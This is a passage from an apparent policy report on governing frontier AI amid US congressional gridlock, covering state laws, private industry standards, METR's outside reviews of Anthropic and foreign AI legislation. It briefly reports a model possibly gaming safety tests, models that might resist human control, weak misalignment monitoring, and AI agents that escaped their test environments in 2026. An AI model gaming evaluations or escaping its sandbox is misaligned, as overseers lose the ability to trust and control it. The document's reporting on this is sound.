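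Good figures on the extra cost of following several state privacy laws instead of one are scarce. A study for California's attorney general estimated in 2019 that companies would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's privacy law, but that figure includes costs that an equally strict national law would also have imposed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that differing state privacy laws could cost businesses over $1 trillion in ten years, assuming all 50 states passed one.

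Colorado hasn't published its own estimate of the costs. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to this on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. That request is reasonable if the rules appear only weeks before they take effect, but it doesn't show that the costs are excessive.

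The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier AI. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the overlap between the two states' laws more important than their differences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across several states on published safety frameworks. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers.

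Another objection is that a few states end up setting rules for the whole country. People in Ohio didn't elect the California legislators whose rules determine how companies test the models Ohioans use. Supporters of state action reply that Congress can replace those rules whenever it agrees on better ones. That reply is less convincing when Congress can't agree, although the Vermont case suggests that a strong state law can help it reach agreement.

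### The constitutional limit

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Courts can also strike down a neutral state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, though they seldom do.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs confined in small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from elsewhere, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The producers argued that a state can't control conduct outside its borders in this way. The Court rejected that as a general rule, but the justices split 5 to 4 over whether the case should continue on the claim that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily.

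State AI laws are fairly safe under this decision if they treat local and outside developers alike. New York also limited the RAISE Act to models that companies develop or operate at least partly in the state, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes. California's SB 53 has no such limit, which may make it slightly easier to challenge. But most of the leading American developers are based in California, so the state has an obvious interest in regulating them.

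### State laws and the five tests

States can regulate technology quickly. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety bill, a year after vetoing a stricter one, and it took effect three months later. But Colorado has had an AI law on its books since 2024 without enforcing one, and a Justice Department lawsuit helped delay California's net neutrality law by more than two years.

A state law is more likely to change what companies do in other states when the product is expensive to vary by state, like food labels and AI models, than when it is cheap to vary, like privacy settings. Even when a company follows the rule elsewhere, people in those states usually can't enforce it, and the company can stop following it there at any time.

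The fines in the frontier AI laws are small relative to developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category, and far less for the leading developers. Publishing a false framework could also lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, which may worry companies more than the fine.

How durable a state law is depends on the source of the state's authority. A president can't repeal a state law, and a federal statute preempting one normally needs 60 Senate votes. But the state's own legislature can weaken the law by simple majority, as Colorado's did. Congress also needed only a simple majority to cancel the federal waivers that California's car rules relied on.

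State legislatures can amend a law more easily than Congress can, and California requires a state department to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year. But the laws still rely on a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which more efficient training could undermine, as with the FRONTIER Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 warned such a threshold could eventually cover routine models.

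## Private standards and company commitments

Companies in many industries follow rules that no government wrote. Adopting such a rule doesn't require a vote in Congress, so polarization can't block it directly. But a company can sign up to a private rule without changing what it does. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, though the developers decide what those frameworks contain.

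### Why companies join, and why some only pretend

Companies usually adopt a private rule because someone they depend on wants it. A retailer can refuse to buy from suppliers that lack a certificate. In the 1890s, fire insurers helped pay for the laboratory that became UL, which still tests American electrical products. Banks that follow the Equator Principles, a set of lending rules from 2003, require an environmental assessment before they finance a large dam or pipeline.

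Employees can have the same effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few did so, the other companies became much more interested in that practice. Amodei gives no figures, and the account flatters his own company.

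Fear of regulation motivates private standards most in industries with a bad reputation. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where citizens and government thought the industry was unsafe or couldn't be trusted. In such an industry, one company's accident can lead to new laws for every company.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways industry codes fail. Companies with the worst records may join to disguise them (adverse selection), members may do less than they promised (moral hazard), and non-members may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

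A simple calculation shows when a member has reason to do more than pretend. Let C be the yearly cost of following the rule, p the chance that someone catches a member that doesn't, and F what that member would then lose. It pays to follow the rule if:

C < p × F

Suppose following a rule costs a company $10 million, and getting caught pretending to follow it would cost $50 million in lost business. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the expected loss is $5 million, so pretending is cheaper. At 30 percent, the expected loss is $15 million, so complying is cheaper. Making membership more prestigious doesn't change this unless companies caught pretending lose their membership, because a company that pretends gets the prestige too.

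### Payment cards

In December 2004 the major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, combined their security rules into one standard for any business that handles card numbers. For example, it requires businesses to encrypt card data sent over public networks. The card networks enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. A network can fine the bank that processes a shop's card payments, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop or stop processing its cards, which few shops could survive.

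At first many large merchants ignored the standard. In December 2006 Visa announced fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline the following year. By the end of 2007, Visa reported that about three-quarters of the largest American merchants complied, up from well under half.

Companies that passed an assessment were not always secure. Target passed one about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from its systems in late 2013. Many companies also fell out of compliance between assessments. In Verizon's surveys, the share of businesses that fully met the standard at an interim check fell from 55 percent in 2016 to 28 percent in 2019.

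A later contract rule had a clearer effect on crime. From October 2015, a shop that couldn't read chip cards generally had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit copies of those cards. Banks had paid for it until then. By 2018, according to Visa, counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops that had installed chip readers. Total fraud fell by less, because some criminals switched to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection.

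### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent every website a signal asking it not to follow the user across the web. The FTC endorsed the idea in December 2010. In February 2012, the main coalition of online advertisers promised at a White House event that its members would honor the signal by the end of the year.

The promise failed within months. Microsoft decided to turn the setting on by default in its browser, and advertisers objected that a default didn't express the user's choice. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, spent years arguing over what counted as tracking and closed in January 2019. In a 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, about 23 percent of American adults said they used the setting, but most large websites ignored it. Websites lost nothing by ignoring it, so F was zero in the calculation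 above.

A very similar signal has since worked better, and the main difference is that companies can be penalized for ignoring it. Global Privacy Control, which developers introduced in 2020, also tells websites that a user objects to the sale of personal data, and California treats it as a legally valid request. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal.

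The threat of legislation also faded. Bills to require Do Not Track had made a voluntary deal look attractive to advertisers in 2011 and 2012, but Congress passed none of them. Gridlock can therefore create the need for a private rule and also weaken it, by reducing the threat of legislation if companies don't cooperate.

### Responsible Care

The best-studied private rules are those of the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care program in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": companies set their own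 targets and graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

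King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a typical facility of a given size and type emitted each year, and compared each one with that figure:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company improved if its average on this measure fell from one year to the next.

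Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, as adverse selection predicts. They also improved more slowly. This difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that check relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

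The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions. But after 1990 non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at their old pace. The program may have directed public pressure at companies outside it, or members may have reported their releases more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

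Later research found a similar result for pollution and a better one for accidents. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxic air pollution, weighted by danger, than comparable plants. In a separate paper, they found that membership reduced accidents by about 69 percent. Members had their own reason to follow the safety advice, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

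The association eventually strengthened the program. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and added a security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credited the research with helping the program improve.

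The nuclear power industry's self-regulation was stronger from the start. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects members' plants, and an operator that ignores its peers risks a shutdown. King and Lenox note that the institute twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Screening DNA orders

Several leading suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen both orders and customers. Its members have long claimed to hold about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary rule, but the figure is an old industry estimate. Share of capacity is also a poor measure of this risk, because someone who wants to build a virus needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

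Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the screening system in 2023, with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, including members of the consortium. The fragments were harmless separately, but the test showed that consortium membership did not guarantee effective screening. Laboratories can also buy machines that print DNA on site, so they don't have to order it from a supplier.

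Private screening can be updated faster than a statute. In October 2025 Microsoft scientists and their partners reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers had already issued a fix, which caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. They did this in months, while Congress still hasn't passed a screening requirement.

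### Climate promises and the banks

In *Beyond Politics* (2017), Michael Vandenbergh and Jonathan Gilligan made the most developed case for private rules as a response to gridlock. They argue that customers, employees, investors and lenders can push companies to cut emissions while governments are deadlocked. They estimate that private action could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about a billion tons a year, roughly 3 percent of global fossil fuel emissions at the time, for a decade. They present this as a way to buy time, not as a replacement for government. They also expect conservatives who dislike regulation to object less to private action.

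In 2017 Walmart asked its suppliers to avoid a total of one billion tons of emissions by 2030, and in 2024 it announced that they had already done so. But suppliers report their own figures, which compare their emissions with what they think they would otherwise have emitted.

Private commitments can also come under political pressure. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican state officials accused such groups of boycotting fossil fuel companies and threatened antitrust action. The six largest American banks left in December 2024 and January 2025, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

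The episode may have done little harm to the climate. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in *Business as Usual* (2024) that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to high-emission industries more than other banks. Vandenbergh and Gilligan's estimate also includes supply chains and household energy use, which don't depend on an alliance of banks. But the episode shows that polarization can destroy a private rule even though no legislature has to approve it.

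### AI companies' frameworks

A frontier developer's safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add before it releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to write one.

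Companies have since made these frameworks stricter in some ways and looser in others. In 2025 Google extended its framework to models that might resist human control, while OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group. Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

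Calvin's list also includes a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53. He calls it weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If he is right, SB 53 shows that holding companies to their promises gives them a reason to promise less in the document that binds them.

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding, which gives the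 companies some reason to take it seriously.

Companies kept their earlier promises to the White House unevenly. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so a company that had good security but kept it secret would score low. Even so, outsiders could not confirm that most of the 16 had kept their promise to protect model weights.

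### Standards, certificates and insurance

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which to adopt and whom to hire to check their compliance. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organization manages AI risks. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it has the required procedures, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

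Like the Responsible Care codes, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures and sets no limit on the harm its products may do. Outside audits can still make such a standard useful. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management that required outside audits, and found that certified American facilities cut their pollution faster than uncertified ones. Responsible Care had no such requirement at the time.

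Auditing the risk of losing control of an AI system is much harder than auditing pollution. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may do well on a safety test only because it learned in training to game such tests.

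Insurers face a similar limit. In April 2025 some Lloyd's of London insurers began selling a policy, developed by the company Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did initially. This kind of policy works for a customer service chatbot because insurers can measure its error rate. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes, so insurers can't set a reliable premium or tell which safeguards deserve a discount.

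### Outside reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to fill the gap in auditing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". From examples that Anthropic withheld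 from the public version, they also concluded that its monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or censored their review, but it removed nothing and their conclusions didn't change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed much deeper access for a study of how far AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could tell readers that evidence had been redacted, but they can't check the conclusions against it.

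METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to the company's policy. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold, can change it, and is the first to judge whether a model has crossed it.

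These reviews can still improve what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version to match an updated review.

### The training delay of November 2026

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that pretraining, the first main stage, would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months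 apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Anthropic's delay will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though he suspects the underlying model's estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

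These estimates are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project favors a much longer pause. They also leave out the security work that Anthropic gave as the reason for the delay. Six weeks of that work could prevent a theft even if it hardly changes when dangerous abilities appear. The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost without a legal order. But nobody outside the company can make it wait until the improvements are finished, and its competitors can keep training.

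### When private rules have worked

| Rule | What a violator could lose | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card security | Money, or the ability to take cards | Outside assessors, for large merchants | Wide adoption, but some breaches |
| Do Not Track | Nothing | Nobody | Most websites ignored it |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Membership, in theory | The members themselves | No faster cuts in pollution |
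| DNA screening | Mainly reputation | Mostly the suppliers | Wide coverage, serious gaps |
| Bank climate alliance | Mainly reputation | Mostly the banks | No clear change in lending |
| AI safety frameworks | Reputation, and modest fines in some states | The developers, with limited outside review | Mixed |

The Tuck School of Business lists similar conditions for success: pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial checks on members, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care's results on accidents suggest that a rule can also work without penalties if it mostly protects the company that follows it.

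AI has no equivalent of the card networks. The cloud companies that supply developers with computing power are best placed to fill that role, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in leading developers and sell AI models of their own. Some proposals would have the government license private regulators instead. Without such regulators, the main pressure on developers is the threat of legislation, which gridlock in Congress makes less credible. State laws and the EU's code of practice restore some of that pressure.

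### Applying the five tests

A company can change its own policy in weeks, as Anthropic did with its training schedule. An industry standard takes longer, and the card networks needed about three years to get most large merchants to comply.

Contracts can apply across more countries than any national law. Shops in most countries, for example, are subject to the same payment card rules. Voluntary promises cover only the companies that make them, and these are often not the companies that regulators worry about most.

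A business that breaks a private rule may face no penalty, as with Do Not Track, or may lose its main way of getting paid. AI frameworks are near the weak end of this range, except where a state law makes them binding.

Private rules don't expire when a new president takes office, but not all of them last. The payment card standard has survived for more than 20 years because the networks that wrote it lose money when fraud rises. The banks' alliance ended after four and a half years, and an AI company can rewrite its framework whenever its board agrees.

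The best argument for private rules is that the people who write them know the technology and can update them quickly as they learn more, without waiting for a legislature. The fix for DNA screening is a good example. But a company can use the same flexibility to lower its safety threshold when a competitor gets ahead.

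## Foreign legislatures and the reach of their laws

American AI companies sell their products abroad, so foreign legislatures can set rules for them whatever Congress does. Several have tried to pass general AI laws since 2021. Their record also helps test whether polarization explains Congress's difficulties, because they differ in how hostile their parties are to each other and in how many veto points a bill faces.

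### South Korea

In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 17 advanced economies, about 90 percent of people in both South Korea and the United States saw strong conflicts between supporters of different parties, the highest shares in the survey. The conflict in South Korea became much worse in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3 and the National Assembly, where opposition parties held a majority, impeached him eleven days later. On December 26 the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. It impeached the acting president the next day.

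The vote is a slightly weaker test than it looks, because the parties had settled the bill before the crisis. A committee unanimously approved the text, which merged 19 bills, a week before martial law, according to the law firm Yulchon. An earlier version, whose drafters had favored a "permit first, regulate later" approach, failed in the previous Assembly because of worries about deepfakes and other generative AI, according to Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*.

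The act's contents also made agreement easier. Companies that use AI in areas such as hiring or health care must tell people in advance, manage the risks and keep a human in charge. AI-generated content needs a label. But the act only encourages risk assessments, and it leaves many definitions to later decrees. It also promises public support for data centers and AI talent. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it wouldn't impose fines for at least the first year.

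South Korea's Assembly passed a first amendment to the AI Basic Act, combining nine bills, in December 2025, weeks before the act took effect (MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025)). Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), a Korean review of the act's first six months, reports that further changes followed in July 2026 but companies still had concerns about what counts as "high-impact" AI.

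### Canada

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, in the same bill as a new privacy law. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. A House of Commons committee began studying it in April 2023, heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). The committee was still going through the bill clause by clause when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on January 6, 2025 (Gowling WLG, *Federal privacy reform*). The prorogation ended the session and killed the bill.

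Party conflict contributed to this. Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority, and from September 2024 a Conservative-led dispute over government documents took up most of the House's time. But for most of the bill's life, another party had agreed to keep the Liberals in power, so the government had more than two years in which it could probably have found the votes. Attard-Frost, a critic of the bill, mainly blames its vague requirements and the government's habit of consulting industry behind closed doors. The government proposed amendments in November 2023, but unions and human rights groups still thought the bill was too weak.

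Combining the two subjects may have made matters worse, since the proposed privacy law died along with the AI act. Attaching a measure to a larger bill often saves it in Congress, but the Canadian bill did not have to pass. In June 2026 the government was preparing its third attempt to update the privacy law, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*. That month it also introduced Bill C-34, which would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. One advocate called it a good first step whose effect would depend on the details (Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

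### Britain

Britain's government had the votes to pass an AI law but didn't introduce one. Labour won the July 2024 election with a working majority of 180, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. That month the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A draft was due by the end of 2024, but 20 months after the speech there was still no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

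In 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, postponed the AI regulation bill by at least a year in favor of a broader one that would also cover copyright (Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*). The Guardian had reported that ministers also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration's position. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, announced 37 bills (Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)), none of them an AI bill (IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

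On December 6, 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models. Most of these models come from the United States and China, and Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to them if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, had disagreed in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to access a model.

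In October the British government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's (2026) opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, which objects to how broad the power is. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

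### The European Union

The EU passed the broadest of these laws, the AI Act, through a demanding process. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It then needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and with one more government they could have blocked the act. Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and it entered into force in August.

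The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it predated ChatGPT by 19 months. The timing helped because legislators could add these rules to a bill already under consideration, which is much easier than starting a new one.

The act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to delay them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images. It took about eight months to pass, compared with more than three years for the original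 act.

### Whether polarization explains the difference

| Legislature | Who could block a bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The opposition majority, or the president by veto | General law with small fines |
| Canada | The opposition parties together | No law after two and a half years |
| Britain | Almost nobody outside the governing party | No bill |
| European Union | Parliament, or a group of member governments | Broad law, partly delayed |

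Britain has few veto points but was not the first to pass a law, so veto points did not decide the outcome. South Korea shows that bitterly opposed parties can still agree on a technology bill if the bill isn't part of their dispute. Congress likewise passed internet laws in October 1998, during the impeachment inquiry into President Clinton.

Four cases are too few to show how much polarization matters, and none of these legislatures has a rule quite like the filibuster. A British government that wanted a strict law could pass one with its own party's votes, while an American majority usually couldn't. But the British case suggests that abolishing the filibuster would not be enough to produce an AI law, because a majority would still have to want one.

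### How parties elsewhere divide over AI

Most parties talk about AI as something to promote. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Keyword searches found 19,411 that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 of these as dealing with its effects on work. The model then classified each speech by whether it described AI as a threat or an opportunity and by the response the speaker favored. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model's labels matched a human coder's about 98 percent of the time on relevance and somewhat less often on what the speech argued.

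Investment and support for adoption made up 55 percent of the responses that speakers mentioned. Regulation or restriction made up 22 percent, training 21 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2 percent. The parties differed mainly in their view of the technology:

- Radical left parties described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a view, and mostly favored regulation.
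- Greens also leaned toward seeing a threat, but favored regulation and investment about equally.
- Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates, and more often favored investment.
- Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties mentioned opportunities in 80 to 86 percent of such speeches.

This resembles the split in Congress, where Democrats are more critical of AI than Republicans. A parliamentary majority may not produce strict rules, partly because the parties most in favor of restriction rarely lead governments. Parties in government were also somewhat more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. Labour's retreat in Britain fits this pattern, but the study doesn't show that taking office makes a party more favorable to AI.

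The study is only indirect evidence about safety laws. It covers speeches about AI and work, not votes, and the largest topic within "regulation" was copyright and the protection of creative industries. Even in 2026, speeches on AI and work were less than 1 percent of the total, so many parties may not have settled on a position. The sample does not include South Korea or the European Parliament.

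### The Brussels effect

A foreign law can change what American companies do at home. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and described five conditions for it in a 2020 book of the same name. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and they must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as European consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be cheaper for a company to follow the rule everywhere than to keep a separate version for Europe. Vermont's food labels spread across the United States for the same reason.

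The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is the best test so far. It took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers around the world. Facebook offered some of the new privacy controls globally but moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from a contract with its Irish subsidiary to one with its American parent, which took them out of the law's reach.

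Broader studies also found mixed results. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after. Websites reduced their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertising services, even when the law didn't cover them. But Jens Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, examined the privacy policies of American online services and found that many treated European users differently from American ones.

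The two results are compatible because a website's basic software tends to be the same for every visitor, but a company can easily check where a user lives before granting a legal right, such as the right to have data deleted. Americans generally can't complain to a European regulator when a company misuses their data in the United States, so the European law has not filled the gap that Congress left.

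AI models meet the last of Bradford's conditions better than personal data does, since developers usually train one model for every market. But a company can release a product late in Europe or not at all. Meta, for example, held back its social network Threads from the EU for five months after the US launch while it worked out how to comply with European law. Britain has a much smaller market than the EU, so Reynolds's fear of losing access is more plausible there.

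South Korea's act shares some features with the European one, including attention to risk and human oversight. One consultant told Andrews that the resemblance wasn't a Brussels effect, because the Korean act responds to the country's own immediate concerns, such as deepfakes. The act also reaches large foreign AI providers, which must appoint a representative in Korea if they have no office there. But a $20,000 fine gives them little reason to change how they build a model.

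### European rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

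In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to comply with the act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a risk framework, give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

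It is hard to say how much the EU's code changed what leading developers do, because they already had safety frameworks. The EU partly made existing promises enforceable, which is still useful because companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a company of Meta's size, the maximum fine would be about $6 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

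The first cases may concern the AI agents that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. But some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the act applies more clearly to finished products than to these tests.

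### American pressure

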